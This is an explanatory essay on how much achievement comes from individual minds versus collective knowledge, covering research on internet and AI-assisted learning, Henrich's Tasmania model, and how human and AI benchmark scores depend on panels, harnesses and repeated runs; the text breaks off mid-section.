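The internet gives people quick access to much of what others know. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as ones about the weather or American history. Across nine experiments, people who had just searched rated their own knowledge higher, although what they had found would not help with the new questions.

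Participants who had searched the internet might have assumed they could use it for those questions too. To check this, the researchers showed participants brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own brain while they answered. Those who had searched chose scans with more activity, which suggests they were thinking of knowledge in their own heads.

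In *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the main finding. People who searched for explanations were more confident than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the information alone doesn't account for the difference. In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own*, Ward (2021) reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who used Google to answer general knowledge questions predicted higher scores on a later test without it than those who relied on memory. That prediction is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since the later test didn't allow looking anything up.

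### Working with AI

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that asking an AI system questions could create the same illusion as using a search engine does. An AI system can also give the user a finished solution as well as information. A good result then reflects what the person and the system achieve together, and may be weak evidence of what the person has learned.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in one of three ways, then took an exam without any help. Some practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a standard or a "tutor" version of a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tutor version gave hints written by teachers and had instructions not to reveal the answer.

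| Aid during practice | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook only | Exam score, compared with notes and textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils without a chatbot did better in the exam than those who had practised with the standard chatbot, and about as well as those who had practised with the tutor, although their practice scores alone would have made them look the weakest. The pupils also misjudged their own skill. Those with the standard chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

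The study used a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong. A better model would raise the practice scores further, but the pupils might learn even less if they had no errors to catch. Pupils who got hints from the tutor avoided the loss that full answers caused, which suggests that the harm depends on how pupils use a chatbot.

Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

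*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how well people judge their own results when they work with AI. In the first, 246 people used an AI system to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population had scored without AI, but overestimated their score by four points. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

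These people were estimating the score they had achieved with the AI's help, so they did not necessarily misjudge their own skill. They may have trusted wrong answers from the AI, or failed to notice when they had misused right ones. The three-point gain comes from a comparison with a separate population, so it is less certain than a gain from a randomised comparison. The four-point overestimate doesn't have this weakness, because it is the difference between people's estimates and their own scores.

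### Alone, or with the usual tools and colleagues?

An examiner or employer might want to know what someone can do alone, or what they can do with the tools and colleagues they normally have. Both are reasonable questions, but the answers can rank people differently. Suppose two applicants take equally hard versions of a test with and without an AI assistant:

| | Score alone | Score with the assistant |
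|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50 | 80 |
| Eli | 70 | 75 |

Dana is the better choice if the assistant will always be available and the test resembles the job. Eli may be better if the work includes tasks the assistant can't do, or if somebody has to notice the assistant's mistakes. A school usually cares about the score pupils get without the assistant, because later lessons build on what they can do themselves.

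Testing people without their usual tools can also be misleading. A programmer tested without documentation may look incompetent, although nobody in the job works that way. But a score earned with one set of tools may not predict performance at an employer with different ones, just as star analysts' rankings often fell when they moved to a weaker bank.

An employer who wants to know how much each applicant adds to the assistant's work also has to test the assistant alone, because neither column shows this. If the assistant scores 78 alone, Dana raises the score by two points and Eli lowers it by three, even though Eli knows more.

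## How much of human achievement comes from individual brains?

Someone who takes a test alone still uses arithmetic, writing and much else that other people invented. The economist Leonard Read pointed out that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the knowledge is spread among thousands of graphite miners, lumberjacks, designers and factory workers. Most of us feel we understand pencils until we try to explain how to make one. In *Collective intelligence*, Ridley (2011) uses Read's example to argue that human achievement is "entirely a networking phenomenon". If so, a vaccine or a space rocket is poor evidence of what one brain can do.

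### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain and its people to neurons. They argue that an invention doesn't require a genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. People copy mostly those who seem successful. Over generations, this produces tools that nobody could have invented alone and that people may use without knowing why they work. Researchers call this process cumulative cultural evolution.

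Some new ideas come from luck, as when Charles Goodyear learned how to harden rubber after accidentally touching it to a hot stove. Others are small improvements (at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan) or combinations of ideas that no one had put together before. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect innovation to speed up when people can learn from more people, when they copy more accurately, and when their copies vary more.

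Muthukrishna and Henrich also point to discoveries that more than one person made at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. This is good evidence that none of the four was indispensable, but not that just anyone could have made these discoveries. Darwin and Wallace resemble the two salespeople who each seemed to add nothing because the other could do the whole job. Wallace would still have arrived at natural selection without Darwin, but if nobody of their ability had been around, the idea might have come much later. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that only a handful of people among millions made each discovery, and that they rely on examples because nobody has studied a random set of innovations.

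### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Their neighbours 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs and fishing nets.

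The model follows one skill, such as making nets, from generation to generation:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation.
2. Copying is imperfect. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount α. Results vary with a spread of β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.
3. The best of these learners becomes the one whom the next generation copies.

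Henrich assumes a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution of results, called the Gumbel distribution. The best of N people is then β ln N above the average, and the average copy is α − 0.577β below the original. The population's average skill therefore changes in each generation by

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β).

The skill improves if the best person is far enough above average to make up for the copying errors. This requires more than e^(α/β − 0.577) learners. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 people who could learn a given craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. The table compares 800 learners with 4,000, using invented error rates for two skills.

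| | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners | Learners needed to avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α = 6β) | +2.9β | +1.3β | 227 |
| Harder skill (α = 8β) | +0.9β | −0.7β | 1,674 |

In the smaller population, the easier skill keeps improving while the harder one decays, although nobody has become less intelligent. Someone may occasionally rediscover the lost technique, but later generations will lose it again.

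The equation also leaves a large role for individual brains. Population size enters only through its logarithm, so a fall from 4,000 learners to 800 reduces the change in skill per generation by 1.6β. An equal improvement in copying accuracy would offset the loss of four fifths of the population. A species of very poor copiers, with α = 20β, would need about 270 million learners to maintain its skill level. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so the model can't show that ability is unimportant.

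### The dispute over Tasmania

Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania that are at least 18,000 years old. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich sees this as the pattern the model predicts, in which harder skills decline as easier ones improve.

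Fish bones also disappear from Tasmania's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. One archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never taken up fishing.

Others have argued that such tools were not worth making in Tasmania's climate. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where it is colder but people had bows, nets and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They also kept in touch with larger populations to the north, as the model would require.

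Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's reading of the record. Bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, mining ochre and teaching a rich repertoire of songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. They also built canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts.

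This is a serious objection, because the model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills first. Tasmanians may never have had many of the other items on Henrich's list, such as boomerangs, so their absence is not evidence of a decline. The Tasmanian case illustrates how a population might lose a skill without its members becoming less able, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

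Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, or people copy whatever is most common, population size makes no difference to skill. Several studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich had considered a mixture in which people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise. If children match their parents on average, this multiplies the average change in skill by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same unless p is zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether people ever look beyond their parents for someone better to copy. In one study that Vaesen and colleagues cite, Siberian hunter-gatherers first learned from their parents and later refined their skills in several ways, including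 copying successful people.

### Do larger societies have more complex tools?

The model has implications beyond Tasmania, so researchers have looked elsewhere for a link between population size and technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two found an effect of population size and six did not. Four of the six linked more complex tools only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail.

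Both positive studies covered people who produced food rather than living only by hunting and gathering. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) report in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. But larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also farms and builds houses, so specialisation could produce the same correlation even if having more people to copy made no difference.

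In defence of the theory, Derex and Mesoudi reasonably point out in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges knowledge, which is hard to measure. A band of 200 people that trades with its neighbours may be learning from thousands. They add that risk affects which tools people need, whereas population size limits which ones they can maintain.

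This reply makes the theory harder to confirm as well as to refute. If a headcount is a poor measure of how many people share knowledge, studies that use headcounts are less convincing whether or not they find an effect.

### Learning in laboratory groups

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one of the tools in each of 15 rounds. The net was harder to make but could earn more. After each round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most players' first tools were worse than those in the video, but the final tools in groups of 8 and 16 were as good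 or better.

Larger groups were also more likely to have someone who still made nets at the end, but this could happen even if being in a larger group didn't help anyone learn. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a lone player would have a 20% chance of making nets in the last round. If members succeed independently, the chance that at least one does is 36% in a group of two, 59% in a group of four, 83% in a group of eight and 97% in a group of sixteen. The number of groups that had given up nets did not differ significantly from this prediction.

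Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex and colleagues' data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex and colleagues replied that individuals in larger groups made nets slightly more often, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The group result on nets records whether at least one member made one. A technology can survive if one person knows it and can teach others, so the net's survival doesn't show that members of larger groups are individually more skilled.

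Another experiment was closer to what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. Muthukrishna and colleagues started with a generation of experts and varied how many people each later participant could learn from. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when participants had fewer people to copy.

But having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes. Over eight generations, participants who each saw one plane from the previous generation increased the average flight by 1.2 metres. Those who saw two or four planes made no significant progress, although the best plane they saw tended to be better than the single plane the others saw. They copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember.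 They also had to look at every plane, whereas players in the net-making game could go straight to a good design. A larger population probably helps only if learners can find the best example and have enough time to copy it.

Too much contact can also make people's ideas more alike, as in the simulations where fully connected scientists settled too early on the worse treatment. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which highly connected groups converged on similar solutions and innovated more slowly than less connected ones.

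### Children and apes

Humans may be so much more successful than other apes because we reason better in general, or because we learn better from one another. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested these explanations by giving the same large set of nonverbal tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. Some tests covered reasoning about the physical world (space, quantities and causes), and others covered social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone. The children were about level with the apes on the physical tests and well ahead on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both, as Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain.

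The toddlers and chimpanzees tied on the physical tests partly because of how the children were chosen. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers picked children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. The more informative finding is that children this age are already far ahead of chimpanzees in social skills. Adults also far surpass apes at physical problems, but the study can't show how much of the improvement after toddlerhood comes from learning from others and how much from a maturing brain.

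Individual brains still matter despite this result, because the ability to learn from others depends on the learner's own brain. A chimpanzee raised among people, for example, can't learn enough from them to become an engineer.

But what an ape can do also depends on its group. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment with honey in holes drilled into logs. Chimpanzees from communities that used dipping sticks made sticks to reach the honey, while those from other communities failed, and ignored or threw away a stick already standing in the hole.

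### Does individual ability still matter?

In his essay, Ridley claims that large brains were "necessary but not sufficient" for civilisation, which the evidence supports well. He also claims that the key to human achievement is not individual intelligence at all. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, because something can be insufficient by itself and still make a great difference.

Suppose that what people achieve equals their ability multiplied by the knowledge their society gives them:

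| | Society with little knowledge (1) | Society with much knowledge (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ability 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Person with ability 3 | 3 | 3,000 |

In this example, knowledge makes a thousandfold difference between societies, and ability makes a threefold difference within each. There is no single right way to divide the 3,000 between brain and culture, as with the tables that A and B could sell only as a pair. How much each matters depends on the comparison. Culture must explain most of the difference between our technology and that of people 10,000 years ago, whose brains were much like ours, while brains must explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Neither comparison shows how much people in the same society differ in their ability to invent things.

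Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a correlation of only 0.20 between IQ and tests of creativity. But even a weak correlation can matter for rare achievements. If both scores are normally distributed, someone two standard deviations above average in IQ is three to four times as likely as someone of average IQ to score more than three standard deviations above average in creativity. Creativity tests are also only a rough proxy for actual inventions.

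Muthukrishna told LSE in 2016 that raw skills vary, but that exposure to new ideas separates an innovator like Steve Jobs from other people (*Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*). People with experience of several cultures do better on creativity tests, which fits his claim. However, inventive people may also seek out more new experiences, so the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

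Individual ability is partly a product of society. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, each extra year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points. An IQ score therefore reflects a person's culture as well as their brain. But the effect of extra schooling doesn't explain why people with the same schooling still differ in IQ.

Cumulative culture also needs people who can work things out for themselves. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's own simulations, cumulative culture is more likely to begin among ancestors who are good at learning alone, because they build up knowledge worth copying. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) used a computer game to compare people against simple learning programs, and found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations. Groups still made more complex objects than individuals could alone.

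### The same dispute in arguments about AI

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used the idea of collective achievement to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still, and so on. In the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in our civilisation. No human brain working alone has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, so he expected that no single machine would either. He expected better AI to come gradually, from civilisation as a whole.

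Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published a reply that year. He stressed how much more humans have achieved than chimpanzees, which is hard to explain without a difference in brains. He had also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. In three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players.

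Chollet's premise that culture is necessary is well supported, but his conclusion also requires the separate claim that better individual minds would add little. AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence against that claim, because a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, whereas research in many sciences has to wait for slow experiments. An AI system can also learn from civilisation's accumulated knowledge, so it can combine that knowledge with a better mind.

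The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already allowed for both routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is "quality superintelligence", a mind much better than a human one, and the other is "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

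Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, combined the two ideas in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he predicted AI that would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Henrich's equation suggests one limit on what such numbers could add, because the benefit of a larger population is β ln N, where β measures how much learners differ. If a million copies of one AI system learned exactly the same thing, β would be zero, and in this model they would make no more progress than a single copy.

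## When AI is compared with humans, is it compared with one person or with many?

Claims that AI has or hasn't reached "human level" often rely on a benchmark, a set of problems that both people and AI systems attempt. The "human score" on a benchmark can be the score of a typical person, a team, or a panel that gets credit for every problem its members solved. On one benchmark from 2026, the panel scored 100% although fewer than half of individual attempts succeeded. AI scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a model may get one attempt at each problem or dozens.

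### "100% solvable by humans"

That benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco and calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans". The phrase means that at least two people beat each game, which doesn't show that any one person could beat them all.

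ARC Prize published the results for 25 of the games. The table shows five of them and the total.

| Game | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| sc25 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

On 15 of the 25 games, most attempts failed.

The 42% is only a rough estimate of what a typical person can do. The game lp85 had 54 attempts while each of the others had 10 to 15, so it has too much influence on the overall rate. The rate is 45% if lp85 is left out, and also 45% if every game is given equal weight. An attempt counts as a success only if the person finishes every level, so four people who finished eight of the nine levels on bp35 are counted as failures.

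People might also have done better under other conditions. They had one attempt at each game in a 90-minute session. They were paid about $130 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they beat. Anyone stuck on a hard game had a reason to give up and try another.

The 100%, on the other hand, follows from how ARC Prize chose the games. It dropped or revised those that proved too difficult, which guaranteed that the panel would beat all the rest. And a panel can beat games that nearly everyone fails. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of beating a game. The chance that at least two succeed is

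1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%.

If each person has a 20% chance, the game passes 62% of the time, and at 42% it passes 96% of the time.

The panel score does show that the games aren't broken or impossible. It is the right standard for asking whether some people can still do things that AI can't, but not for asking whether AI does as well as a typical person.

### From the second-best player to the median player

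ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by comparing how many actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best person's result on that level. ARC Prize found that this made luck too important, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest possible number of actions, so it switched to the median player's result.

The old baseline had another problem. The second-best player on one level may do badly on the next, so a baseline built level by level can be better than any real person. An invented example with four players shows this:

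| Actions needed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Carla | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Dan | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Second-best on each level | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Median on each level | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

Nobody comes close to a total of 50, but two of the four match the median baseline.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so one poor level no longer rules out an overall score of 100%. Together, the two changes raised both human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

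Even the median player may be better than the typical participant. Someone who never finishes a level has no action count for it, so the median presumably covers only those who finished. On the last level of bp35, that would be two people out of 14.

A human score of 100% therefore means that each game was beaten by at least two members of a panel. To get the same score, an AI system has to beat every level of every game itself, about as efficiently as the median player.

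AI systems have now met this stricter standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

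| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest with the standard harness, at 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. None of these scores can be compared directly with the 42%, which covers the public games and ignores efficiency.

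### When did AI overtake people on ARC-AGI-2?

The previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) announced that "Humans can solve 100%" of it. Again, this meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle, out of an average of nine or ten who tried it.

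Each person had two guesses, and so does an AI system. But ten people have twenty guesses between them.

Several figures for individuals are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average human score of 60% in *ARC-AGI-2*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle. These two averages may be too high for a comparison with AI, because puzzles that most people found easy went into a training set that isn't used to score AI systems. Some commentators put the average on the hidden puzzles used for scoring at about 53%.

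The date when AI overtook people depends on which figure one uses. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best model scored 37.6% in December 2025, and the best system built around a model scored 54%. A year later, the winner of ARC Prize's annual contest scored 91.25%.

| Human standard | Score | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person on the hidden puzzles, low estimate | 53% | By December 2025 |
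| Average person, Epoch AI's figure | 60% | Between December 2025 and December 2026 |
| Average by puzzle | 75% | Between December 2025 and December 2026 |
| Solved by at least two people | 100% | Not with the contest winner's 91.25% |

The AI scores come from different hidden sets, but this should matter little because ARC Prize matched the sets so that human accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point.

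Mixing individual and panel scores can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are considerably harder for people than those in ARC-AGI-1, the first in the series. Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, while the new ones took 2.7 minutes on average. But someone who compares only the scores might think the new puzzles are slightly easier, because two people who did all the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the panel score for ARC-AGI-2 is 100%.

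### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI systems. To measure how well people do on it, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT in 2025 for about forty strong mathematics students and specialists. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models at the time, attempted the same problems.

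| | Share solved | Problems solved, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Best team | 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The model did better than the average team but worse than the best one. Together, the teams solved every problem the model solved. The gaps between the first three rows are only one or two problems out of 23, so they could easily be due to chance.

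Each of these human scores reflects the work of several people. The lowest came from four or five people working together, and the highest took about forty people roughly 180 hours in total. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, or between two and eight hours for all 23.

The eight teams together solved only 35% of the problems because they mostly solved the same ones. On average, each problem that any team solved was solved by more than four of the eight. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them (1 − 0.81⁸).

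Epoch AI argued that a fair human score for the contest lay between 20% and 30%. It considered 19% too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and 35% too high because people got eight attempts at each problem while the model got one.

The contest also had a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the team average rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, although it had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores may be similarly inflated.

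AI has since surpassed all these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems harder than those in the contest. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer Epoch AI benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. The human score on it was then zero, even if all the world's mathematicians are counted as one group.

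### One run, a vote or any of many runs

An AI model can give a different answer each time it attempts a problem. Researchers can report how often a single run is right, how often the most common answer across several runs is right, or how many problems at least one run solves. Suppose a test has 100 problems. A model gets 20 of them right 90% of the time, another 20 right 30% of the time, and the remaining 60 never. If its wrong answers never coincide and it chooses at random when answers tie, it can expect the following scores:

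| Way of scoring | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One run | 24% |
| Most common answer in five runs | 31% |
| At least one of five runs is right | 37% |

All three figures correctly describe the same model. A user can reach 31% by running the model five times and taking the most common answer, but reaching 37% requires recognising the right answer whenever it appears.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems. It also graded 16 runs that OpenAI had done with ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web. The table gives the share of problems that at least one run solved.

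| Number of runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not tested |

GPT-5 is slightly ahead on a single run, but ChatGPT Agent is ahead from four runs onwards, so their ranking depends on how many runs are counted. Web search is a likely reason for the change, since some of the problems require obscure knowledge. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system in the study solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem across its 32 runs.

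A vote over the 32 runs of GPT-5 could not have scored more than 46%.

Like the teams at MIT, repeated runs mostly solve the same problems. If a second run had been independent of the first, the two together would have solved about 50% of the problems instead of 35%. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however often it ran.

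The single-run score best describes what a user can expect from a model. The score for many runs is a better guide to what the next models may do reliably, which is why Epoch AI calculated it. Together, all the AI systems in the study had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI estimated that those systems would solve no more than 70% even with unlimited runs, but this limit did not apply to newer models.

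Combined scores can also reveal a weakness in a test. In the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs searched through huge numbers of possible rules. Chollet and colleagues concluded that almost half the puzzles might be solvable by this kind of brute-force search, and designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist it. The combined score was good evidence about the puzzles, even though no single program came close to it.

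Sometimes the repetition happens inside a system that receives a single score. In 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-2 entry that scored 87.22%. In that entry, several agents write and test solutions separately, and a "refiner" then inspects and revises their answers. Calling this the score of "an AI" is reasonable if people will use the whole system, but it isn't the score of one agent working alone.

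### Ten forecasters against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares one group with another rather than a group with an individual. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time.

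The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

But people still did better than bots when compared as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The team result may differ because combining forecasts helped the bots more, as it would if their errors cancelled out more. So the same tournament supports the claim that AI has drawn level with expert forecasters, if teams are compared, and the claim that the best forecasters are still human, if individuals are compared.

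The result also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. If the organisers picked the ten best bots by their results on the same questions, part of that team's score would be due to luck.

The professionals were also selected, so a tie with them implies that the bots would probably beat ten ordinary people. An average of ordinary people's forecasts would be a much lower "human baseline".

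### What a comparison should state

Readers can interpret a comparison between people and AI only if they know how many people or runs each score comes from, how the researchers selected them, how much time and which tools they had, and what rule turned their answers into one score. Here are those details for two combined scores on FrontierMath:

| | People: 35% | GPT-5: 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 40 people in eight teams | 32 runs |
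| Selection | Strong mathematics students and specialists, mostly from the Boston area | One model, at a medium level of reasoning effort |
| Time | Four and a half hours for 23 problems | Ten times Epoch AI's usual limit on generated text, for each problem |
| Tools | Internet and programming, but no generative AI | No web search |
| Rule | Right if any team is right | Right if any run is right |

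The two scores use the same rule, but they don't show that GPT-5 was better than the teams, because they cover different problems and GPT-5 had four times as many attempts at each one. A fairer test would give both sides the same problems and compare one run with the average team, or eight runs with eight teams.

No single rule suits every purpose, so it helps if researchers publish the result of every attempt. ARC Prize's headline figure for ARC-AGI-3 is 100%, but it also published the number of attempts and successes for 25 games, so anyone can calculate the 42% success rate.

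## Do groups that include AI agents achieve more than their best member?

Groups that include AI agents can achieve more than their best member, but mostly when the members hold different information or have different abilities. When all the agents see the same question, discussing it seldom beats a simple vote. People working with AI tend to do better than people alone, but often worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone.

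AI groups are harder to judge than human ones because their results also depend on how much computing they use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a large number of agents working together. This doesn't show that the agents needed one another, because the same amount of computing could have run many separate attempts, one of which might also have succeeded.

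### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues therefore compare a group with as many separate agents as the same budget would pay for. They count the budget in tokens, the pieces of words that a model generates. All the agents are copies of one model, and the comparison has three steps:

1. Run agents separately, each with the information that one group member has, and find the average number of tokens per agent, c₁.
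2. Let the group do the task and count its tokens, k. The group then costs as much as n = k/c₁ separate agents.
3. Compare the group's accuracy with that of one agent (level 1), a majority vote of n separate agents (level 2), and pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of the n gets right (level 3).

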